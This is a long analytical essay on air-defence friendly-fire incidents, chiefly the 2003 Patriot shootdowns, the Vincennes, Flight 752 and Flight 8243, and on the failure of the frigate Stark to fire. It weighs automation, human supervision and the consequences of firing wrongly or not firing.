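In 1994, the F-15 pilots made the identification themselves and chose to fire on the helicopters. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air-defence system's software misidentified the aircraft in two shootdowns, and in the second it also launched the missile. The inquiries into these shootdowns contain the clearest public evidence that a weapon's mistakes can deprive its owner of the speed they hoped to gain from it.

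### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew runs the engagement. The radar tracks each object, and a computer classifies it as an aircraft, cruise missile, anti-radiation missile, ballistic missile or other type. The computer relies mainly on how the object flies, but it also treats a missing IFF (identification friend or foe) reply as evidence of a hostile missile. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen. They are supposed to combine it with information from other sources and check the rules of engagement before approving the shot in semi-automatic mode or deciding whether to stop it in automatic mode. They can also abort an interceptor in flight.

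John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls asking one of the main contractor's engineers where the rules for the automatic mode came from. The engineer said his company had adapted them from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer controlled the battle. Its targets would have been nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. In the firing rule, *p* was high and *G* was enormous, so it made sense to fire at almost anything.

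Patriot covers a lower and busier part of the sky. Studies that Hawley worked on before it entered service in 1984 suggested that its rules were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. Operators in that mode also had few ways to influence the computer's choices short of stopping an engagement.

The Army came to accept automatic operation during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step and crews switched Patriot to automatic. Hawley heard anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses. In his view, the apparent success made the Army complacent. It used less experienced crews, trained them for less time, and ignored a paper he wrote in 1992 warning of trouble. Tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley's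 *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), operators' training did not include this information.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed an RAF Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. The best public account is the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq and had just begun descending towards its base. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

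The lack of a reply to the query had already helped the track meet the computer's criteria for a missile, so a crew who also took it as confirmation would have been using the same evidence twice.

The board named eight contributory factors:

- The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
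- The rules of engagement did not prevent a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- Firing doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.
- The battery was operating alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.
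- It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its encrypted Mode 4 equipment was working.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- Planners had not taken the Patriots' positions and likely missile arcs into account when they set the return procedures.
- The instructions for aircrew flying without IFF were misleading.

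Some of these factors may have made no difference that night. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, for instance, the Tornado would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The board was more confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

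*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, uses a method for finding mismatches between what people believe about a system and its real state. The battery's crew wrongly believed that a missile was coming, and the Tornado's crew wrongly believed that their IFF worked. A procedure existed for returning with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

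The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Another IFF query would not have helped, but watching the aircraft for longer would have provided evidence that did not depend on the transponder.

The British board says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains the discrepancy, but they may have timed different things, such as the whole approach and the final decision. One reason to prefer the British figure is that the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. If the crew had only ten seconds, the flight path might not have had time to change.

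Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Suppose a short delay would let the crew identify nine out of ten friendly aircraft, but would raise the chance of a real missile destroying the radar by 20 percentage points. If the two losses are equally bad, waiting is better unless the crew are more than 82% sure that they face a missile. If losing the radar is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a crew could reasonably wait even when a missile was quite likely.

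### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later, the radar of a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

The Defense Science Board says that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* agreed and said the pilot "did the right thing". A pilot being tracked by a missile radar has little time to find out whose it is. In the Tornado case, the battery's crew had fired for much the same reason, believing the aircraft was hostile and having little time to check.

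The F-16 incident is weak evidence that pilots had stopped trusting Patriot, because the pilot apparently didn't know what he was shooting at. The last e-mail home from Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, is better evidence. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns about flying over Iraq.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

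On 2 April, Patriot units had moved up to the Karbala area to protect advancing troops from possible chemical attack. White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back from Baghdad. According to a reconstruction by CNA (2018), a US research organisation, an E-3 radar aircraft was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and nobody connected its tracks with the E-3's.

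Then one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for it and the troops it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which described everyone as "increasingly confident" because the two reports matched.

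There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report added much less evidence than it seemed to. An IFF query would not have exposed the mistake either, because a false track returns no reply.

The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified a track as one. Only the launchers' standby status was preventing the system from firing, so once they were ready, the first available launcher fired.

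Because of the safeguard, a routine preparatory step triggered the launch. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor that killed White was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own radar seeker to steer into its target. Hawley believes that the seeker searched for the missile, found White's jet instead and homed in on it.

Other accounts differ. CNA says that the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile, and the Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right that the track did not come from an aircraft, better software for telling aircraft from missiles would not have helped. CNA and Hawley agree that a change of launcher status led the system to fire automatically.

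Standby created an opportunity for delay, but nobody used it to check the track. According to CNA, the operator did not examine the track's details before giving the order and had not been following the information that identified the jets as friendly.

### "Took Patriot out of the fight"

Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After White's death, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so Hawley says the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". No Patriot fired again during the campaign.

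Commanders had lost trust in the system in two steps. They first tried to keep its speed while adding a check, and when that failed they gave up the speed. A battery's ability to respond in seconds is of little use if it has to wait for permission from another service's headquarters. Under the firing rule, a commander should hold back a weapon that he expects to kill more friendly forces than it saves. After two losses in 12 days, the Air Force had reason to fear that the Patriot was such a weapon.

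Holding Patriot back did no harm, but only because the Iraqis happened to launch no more missiles for it to shoot down. Patriot had engaged nine missiles in the first two weeks of the war. At the same rate, about ten more would have threatened defended areas in the rest of the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied. The case is therefore good evidence that unreliability can cancel the advantage of speed, but it does not show that a side lost a battle as a result.

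Patriot's automated defences were largely successful against ballistic missiles in Iraq. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were assigned to defend. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded. The missiles caused no damage or loss of life to coalition forces. The board judged the missile defence "a substantial success", though it noted that the targets were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had in 1991.

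Patriot units also held fire when they had good reason to. US Central Command told Arms Control Today that the units did not fire at six other missiles because of where the missiles were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The coalition won quickly and lost few aircraft. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war.

Three airmen died in the two shootdowns. Nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed, but a single hit on a crowded base could have killed many more than three. Patriot may well have saved more lives in Iraq than it took, even with the automatic mode the Army used. The inquiries found several missed chances to prevent each shootdown, which suggests that Patriot could have saved those lives without killing the airmen.

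Hawley wants the Army to keep using automation. He thinks a mass raid of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people approving each shot, and that an operator who trusts the system too little can also cause a defeat by not letting it work. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, went further and argued that air defence had become too complex, and the threats too fast, to manage without automated support.

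### Four explanations

The investigators largely agreed on what had gone wrong but gave the causes different weight.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to a failed IFF transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. This explanation is true but incomplete. Transponders fail regularly, and a defence is unreliable if it shoots down any friendly aircraft that flies the wrong way with a failed transponder.

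The British board treated the faulty IFF as one of eight causes, most of which concerned the battery or the organisation around it. It also criticised the criteria for classifying a target as a missile. Narrower criteria could have kept the Tornado from being classified as a missile without requiring extra decision time. They would also have increased the risk of missing an unfamiliar type of missile, so the board wanted the criteria matched to the threat from Iraq.

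The Defense Science Board focused on problems beyond a single battery, such as the weak communication links that left batteries isolated. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

Hawley supports the board's call for more operator control but doubts that people can exercise it well without much better preparation. He and his colleagues use a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan to describe how automation turns an operator into a monitor. Patriot's two modes correspond closely to levels five and six, which give the operator very different jobs. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, so an inattentive operator delays the shot. At level six, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto, so the shot goes ahead if the operator is inattentive.

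Watching for rare errors is hard. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who monitor a system lose track of the situation because they are not handling it themselves, and they lose skills they rarely practise. They also learn to stop checking after a long run of correct results.

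Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". An army cannot tell how much supervision a weapon is getting just because it has appointed a human supervisor. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills", and Hawley argues that such training makes people brittle in the same way as the software, so that they do well in situations they have rehearsed and badly in others.

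The explanations lead to different views about who was responsible. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. CNA stresses human error but traces much of it to decisions made long before the launch. For example, planners had not set up return corridors for aircraft, and the E-3's crew had not worked with other units to build a shared picture of the sky.

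CNA's list and the British board's imply that forces must do much of the work of identifying friendly aircraft before an engagement starts. Exchanging flight routes or setting the correct codes in advance takes no time from the crew's final minute. A force that prepares well can therefore be faster and more accurate than one that leaves identification to the last moment.

### Repairs and later tests

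After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. It added oversight to engagement decisions, included similar incidents in training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It also replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Operators must explicitly consent to an engagement while the setting is on, so they can get a launcher ready without also giving permission to fire.

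Another proposal was to move the decision from the two people in a battery's van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. The larger team would have more information, but the Army first had to show that the team could decide in time. The RAF's review recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

Training changed less. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened it much and still moved people out of Patriot crews before they became proficient. Most of his team's proposals for building expertise had stalled.

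Similar errors recurred in tests. The Army designed a software upgrade called PDB-6 partly to correct the faults seen in Iraq, but Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents were "all-too-frequent" when soldiers tested it. The soldiers had not met their training goals before the test, so it could not show how much of the problem was due to the software and how much to the crews. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

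Hawley gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the mistakes had become rarer. He had also been arguing for years that the Army was neglecting training, but his 2011 article quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, as saying that the latest test showed Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

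## Inquiries into airliners shot down by air defences on alert

The Patriot missile system's software misidentified the aircraft in both shootdowns of 2003. The US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer held correct data on the airliner, but the crew misinterpreted it. A state that destroys a foreign airliner loses none of its own forces, so the shootdown can harm its cause only through politics and law.

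### A climbing airliner that the crew thought was diving

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US inquiry, and his findings appear with his superiors' comments in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended sending such a ship on the grounds that Iran's Silkworm missiles could arrive from the shore within seconds. Like Patriot, Aegis was built to counter fast attacks and was operating in busy civilian airspace, in this case with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week.

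That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the ship's helicopter, and at 6:43 GMT the Vincennes opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and climbed towards the ship. One of the ship's guns jammed during the fight. To aim the other, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

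Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. He was watching the boats for most of that time, and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Much of what Rogers knew about the aircraft was true but did little to show whether it was a fighter or an airliner. It had come from an airfield with fighters, it was heading straight for him, it gave off no radar signals his ship could detect, and it ignored his warnings. An airliner bound for Dubai would have done the same, so each of these observations had an evidence ratio close to one. The Vincennes was a mile from the centre line of the airway, so anything following the airway would fly towards the ship. The crew sent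 five of their nine warnings on a military frequency that airliners normally cannot receive, and addressed some of them to an "Iranian fighter".

Two reports did point to a fighter, and both were wrong.

Flight 655's transponder was sending a civilian code in Mode III, which all aircraft use. A sailor announced that he had also seen a code in Mode II, a military mode, and that it matched an Iranian F-14. To query an aircraft, he had to set a range gate, which limited the distance from which his equipment accepted replies. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could carry its signal to the ship. The main Aegis system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

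The second was about altitude. In the last half-minute or so before Rogers decided, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Aegis showed it climbing steadily, from 900 feet when the radar first detected it to about 12,000 feet when Rogers turned the firing key. The crew's own radio warnings had correctly given its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 10,000. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the petty officer's reports without looking at the console in front of him, which Crist said would have shown immediately that the aircraft was climbing.

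Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who were already sure that they faced an F-14 unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might simply have read out the range and others might have mistaken it for the altitude. Faulty memory caused errors too. One crewman recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but it only reached that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

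This example uses invented numbers to show how much the two false reports could matter. Suppose Rogers began by thinking a fighter and an airliner equally likely. If each false report was five times more likely to come from a fighter, the two together would have made him 96% sure the aircraft was a fighter. If the correct data, a civilian code and a steady climb, were each three times more likely to come from an airliner, they would have made him only 10% sure it was a fighter.

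He also had in mind the US frigate Stark, on which an Iraqi attack had killed 37 sailors the year before. If he expected an attack to kill that many of his own crew, and weighed only their lives against those of the 290 passengers and crew, the firing rule required him to be at least 89% sure he was under attack. If he expected to lose his whole crew of about 400, the threshold fell to 42%. If he was only 10% sure, firing made sense, even with the whole crew at risk, only if he counted each sailor's life as worth more than six passengers' lives.

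Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that either error was decisive, because an attacker could also climb or send a civilian code, and the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile". His argument shows that correct data could not have proved the aircraft harmless, but they could still have shown that it was much less likely to be a fighter.

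The captain of the US frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew had identified it as an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, but his crew's identification shows that people could read the available data correctly in the time they had.

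Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on his computer, he "might not have engaged". That is strong evidence against the assumption that a person in the loop makes a weapon more accurate, but weaker evidence that the computer should have made the decision, since Aegis did not try to identify types of aircraft. The ship's automatic rule for labelling tracks as enemies applied only above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, so it would not have applied to the airliner. But standing orders required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a program that followed those orders would have put that label on every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas.

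The equipment also made the crew's errors more likely. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and Crowe recommended adding an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. With that indicator, Rogers could have checked the report of a dive in a second or two, without losing useful decision time.

### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US and allied troops. It was retaliating for the American killing of Qassem Soleimani, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Guard expected a counterstrike and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from the city's main airport at 6:12 a.m., and one of the launchers shot it down within minutes. All 176 people aboard died.

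Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its investigators later described a series of errors by one launcher's crew. After the launcher was moved at 4:54 a.m., the crew misaligned its direction system. DW reported the error as 107 degrees in July 2020, and the final report of March 2021 gave 105. An airliner coming from the airport to the southeast therefore appeared to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message never arrived. He fired without the centre's approval, against his orders. The centre had cleared the airliner for take-off four minutes earlier, Janes (2020) noted, so a working link might have exposed the error.

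The head of the Guard's aerospace force said at the time that the operator had ten seconds to decide. More time on the same radar would not have helped him much, because a misaligned launcher shows the aircraft in the wrong place on every sweep.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens, appointed a team of officials with access to classified intelligence to examine Iran's account. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the team accepted much of it. They considered a misalignment likely and found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval. They found no evidence of jamming or of a planned attack on the airliner, and thought an overloaded command system could explain the lost message.

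The Canadian team disagreed with Iran about whose failure it was. Nine flights had left the airport that night before Flight 752, four of them after 4:54. If the launcher was tracking them, each should have appeared in the wrong direction, giving the commanders a chance to notice the error. Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, in which case nobody could have noticed the error from the earlier flights. The team doubted this because a military expecting an attack was unlikely to leave a launcher idle. It thought the unit had probably been operating for about six hours.

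The team also criticised Iran for keeping the airspace over Tehran open. The authorities rated the risk of misidentification as low, and their only precaution that covered Flight 752 was to have the military approve each departure. They did not warn airlines, and their first airspace notices, issued three hours after the crash, concerned other parts of the country.

Closing the airspace would have helped the air defences as well as the passengers. By the end of the night, ten airliners had taken off and no American missiles had arrived, so almost everything the launcher could have detected near the airport was civilian. With the airliners on the ground, an unknown object would have been much more likely to be a missile, and the operator could have fired sooner with less risk. Before the strike on Iraq, a closure might have revealed the plan, but by 6 a.m. the strike was no longer a secret.

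A launcher that physically could not fire without a code from the centre would not have shot down Flight 752. But with the link down, it could not have fired at a real cruise missile either. Iran's commanders had chosen between these risks when they ordered operators not to fire without approval, but the operator took his command's silence to mean the decision was his. Software might have followed the order more reliably, but the 105-degree alignment error would still have affected it unless someone had programmed it to check its alignment against known flights.

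### Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. Something exploded outside the aircraft and damaged its controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

Three days later President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say that Russia had hit the aircraft. In October 2025 he told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He blamed the presence of a Ukrainian drone and technical faults in the Russian air-defence system, and promised compensation.

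If Putin's account is right, a fault in an air-defence system killed civilians during a real attack. He did not say whether the fault lay in the radar, the missiles or the software, or whether a person had approved the launch. The case therefore provides little evidence about automation, but it is useful for judging the consequences of such mistakes.

### What the shootdowns cost the states that fired

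The United States faced few consequences for shooting down Flight 655. Polls found that most Americans blamed Iran. Crist censured one officer, but the US Department of Defense withdrew the censure within two weeks. Rogers kept his command and later received a medal for his service in it. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled. Without accepting legal liability, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 for each victim. The total was far less than the price of a cruiser like the Vincennes, which was around $1 billion.

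The shootdown may even have served American interests. Two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its war with Iraq, after refusing it for a year. Some historians argue that Iran's leaders thought the attack was deliberate and concluded that the United States was about to join the war against them. But Iraq had also been winning back territory since April, partly with chemical weapons, and Iran was running out of money and volunteers. The timing fits both explanations, and the shootdown probably only strengthened a case for peace that Iranian officials were already making. Even so, the episode is some evidence against the claim that wrongful shootdowns always harm the state responsible.

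Investigators at first suspected that Iran had ordered the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people, in retaliation for the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. A Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer instead, so there is no good basis for counting those deaths among the consequences of the shootdown.

Iran gained nothing by shooting down Flight 752, since the expected American strike never came. Huge crowds had mourned Soleimani that week, but when the government admitted on 11 January that Iran had shot down the airliner, protesters in Tehran and other cities denounced the Guard and the supreme leader. The protests subsided without changing who governed. The victims' families campaigned for years for Canada to list the Guard as a terrorist organisation, which it did in 2024.

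Iran offered the families $150,000 for each victim. An Ontario court awarded C$107 million to the families of six of the dead, and Iran responded by suing Canada at the International Court of Justice for allowing such claims, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Asked to Open Case Against Iran over Downing of Flight*. Ontario's highest court also upheld a ruling that the airline whose plane Iran shot down must compensate the families in full, Particle.news reported in early 2026.

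Two international cases against Iran are moving slowly. In one, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. Iran disputes the court's jurisdiction, and in January 2026 the four states were still waiting for a hearing on that objection.

The same states opened a second case in January 2024 at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets rules for civil flying. They accuse Iran of breaking the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's governing council accepted jurisdiction on 17 March 2025, and Iran appealed a month later (International Court of Justice, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025). The appeal paused the ICAO case, according to the victims' association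 (PS752 Justice, *The Case Timeline*). The four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran*, 2026).

More than six years after the crash, the states were still arguing about who may judge the case. The facts are less disputed. In its own appeal, Iran (2025) describes its military's "erroneous shooting down" of the airliner. The four states have some reason for hope at ICAO. In May 2025 its council found Russia responsible under the same rule for the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the first time it had decided such a dispute on the merits. But the council cannot force a government to pay.

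Russia's loss was mainly diplomatic. Azerbaijan's national airline suspended flights to several Russian cities, its government closed a Russian cultural centre in Baku, and Aliyev publicly accused Moscow of a cover-up and threatened to go to an international court. The shootdown was only one cause of the dispute, as relations became much worse in mid-2025 after Azerbaijanis died in a Russian police operation. Still, Putin's admission in October came at a meeting meant to repair the relationship, which suggests that the shootdown had contributed to the damage.

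The penalty for the state that fired seems to depend less on the number of dead than on what the offended country can withhold. Iran in 1988 was isolated and losing a war. Canada had cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2012 and had little left to break off. Azerbaijan lost far fewer people than either, but Russia wanted its trade routes and its goodwill. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they support the claim that a wrongful shootdown adds a penalty which a commander cannot predict when he fires. None of them supports the stronger claim that it brings strategic defeat. In the firing rule, *L* includes this penalty, which can be small for a powerful state that has killed the citizens of an enemy.

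### What a state can find out about itself

Only the state that fired has access to the launch records, the crew and their orders, so its own inquiry is often the best source on the decision to fire, even though that state also has the most to hide.

Fogarty's inquiry is most convincing where its findings embarrassed the Navy. Data from the ship's tapes contradicted the crew's sworn recollections, and he published this. His conclusion that nobody was culpable, and Crowe's that Iran bore the principal responsibility, deserve less trust because the military was judging its own people. In its warnings to the airliner, the crew claimed that the Vincennes was in international waters, but Fogarty found that the ship had entered Iranian waters during the fight with the boats. The Pentagon at first classified that finding, and Crowe later acknowledged on American television that the ship was in Iranian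 waters when it fired.

Iran's admissions call for more caution. Admitting to a misaligned launcher and a disobedient operator was embarrassing, but it also confined the blame to a few junior men. Iran's investigators belonged to the civil aviation authority, which answers to a government ministry. The Canadian prime minister accused Iran of bulldozing the crash site before outside experts arrived. The investigators' final report added no new details about the shootdown, according to the Associated Press' *Iran’s final report on Ukraine jet crash blames human error* (2021).

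As an outsider, the Canadian team had intelligence but no access to the site, the launcher or the witnesses, so it could say only that it knew of nothing to contradict Iran's account of the unauthorised launch. It was also not neutral, because its government was seeking reparations. Iran rejected its report, according to Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight*. The safest points to rely on are therefore those both sides accept, chiefly the misalignment and the mistaken identity.

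Flight 8243 shows how much an investigator from a third country can establish. Kazakhstan led the inquiry and had the wreckage because the aircraft came down there. Its preliminary report in February 2025 described damage from metal objects that had struck the aircraft from outside, but did not identify the weapon they came from. The public learned about the two missiles from Putin.

Accidents in conflict zones account for a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. ICAO changed its rules in March 2026 after years of lobbying by the families of Flight 752 victims. From 23 November 2028, a state with a conflict of interest may hand an investigation to another state or invite outside observers, and investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay. The state where the aircraft crashed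 still decides whether to hand over the investigation, even if its own forces shot the aircraft down.

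## Inquiries into ships and bases hit because they did not fire

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet flew towards the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The crew never fired back, and 37 sailors died. Less than 14 months later, another American warship in the Gulf, the Vincennes, made the opposite mistake when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Inquiries into attacks like the one on the Stark contain the strongest evidence for speed, because they show how much harm a delay of a few minutes can do.

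### The Stark

The U.S. Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, which reconstructs the evening minute by minute. The table combines his findings with distances and other details from an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

| Minutes before the first hit | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 65 | The captain, Glenn Brindel, knows of an Iraqi jet some 200 nautical miles away, which a US radar aircraft is tracking |
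| 11 | The Stark's own radar picks up the jet at 70 nautical miles |
| 7 | Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, in charge of the combat information center, learns that it will pass within four nautical miles; its radar briefly locks on to the ship |
| 6 | A radar operator asks to send a standard warning, and Moncrief replies, "No, wait" |
| 4 | The jet turns towards the ship, 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody notices |
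| 2 | The jet fires its first missile; a lookout reports the light as a surface contact; Moncrief notices the turn |
| 1 | The jet fires its second missile; the crew radio their first warnings and arm the decoy launchers |

Brindel had gone to his cabin, and when Moncrief finally sent for him, nobody could find him. Nobody was operating the weapons control console. The ship's second-in-command was sitting there, and the ensign who went to take over the console first had to ask him to get up. A lookout shouted that a missile was inbound, but the warning never reached Moncrief.

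This was a slow decision, and the crew had identified the aircraft mostly correctly. Five minutes before the hit, they told their headquarters that it was an Iraqi F-1 Mirage, a type they knew could carry Exocets. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, indicates that it was really a Falcon 50, a converted business jet, but knowing this would not have changed the decision. The crew's mistake was about what the pilot intended. The pilot apparently saw only a blip on his radar and took the Stark for an Iranian ship, so the attack was also a case of firing on the wrong target before identifying it.

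Moncrief had some reason to expect the jet to fly past. Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. That record is consistent with a risk to American ships of up to about 1% per mission. At that rate, a captain who shot down every Iraqi jet on an attack profile would have destroyed about 100 harmless ones for each attack he prevented, and Iraq was close to being an ally.

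But he had options besides shooting. For a radio warning, *L* in the firing rule is close to zero, so it was worth sending one even if the chance of an attack was one in 1,000. Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had asked an approaching Mirage to identify itself at 39 miles, turned broadside so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed its decoys. The Iraqi pilot never turned towards it. He may not have meant to attack, but these steps had almost no downside for the Coontz and would have saved its crew several minutes if he had.

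The Stark's last defence was Phalanx, a radar-guided gun designed to destroy missiles in their final seconds of flight. Sharp found that it was on standby throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet 19 minutes before the first hit and had not returned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft.

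His worry was reasonable. A later Pentagon report on depleted uranium describes how, during an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired at decoys released by the battleship Missouri and hit the Missouri. However, Brindel's crew could have switched the gun to automatic when the jet's radar locked on, seven minutes before his ship was hit, and switched it back once the jet had left.

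It is less certain that the gun would have saved the ship. The missiles approached near the edge of the arc it could cover, and the Stark never turned to give it a clear shot. The gun had also been intermittently failing one of its tests because of a badly connected wire. Even so, this is the strongest case in any of these inquiries for letting a machine fire, because the first missile took about two minutes to arrive, the gun only needed switching to the right mode, and the people who should have switched it were absent or busy.

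### HMS Sheffield

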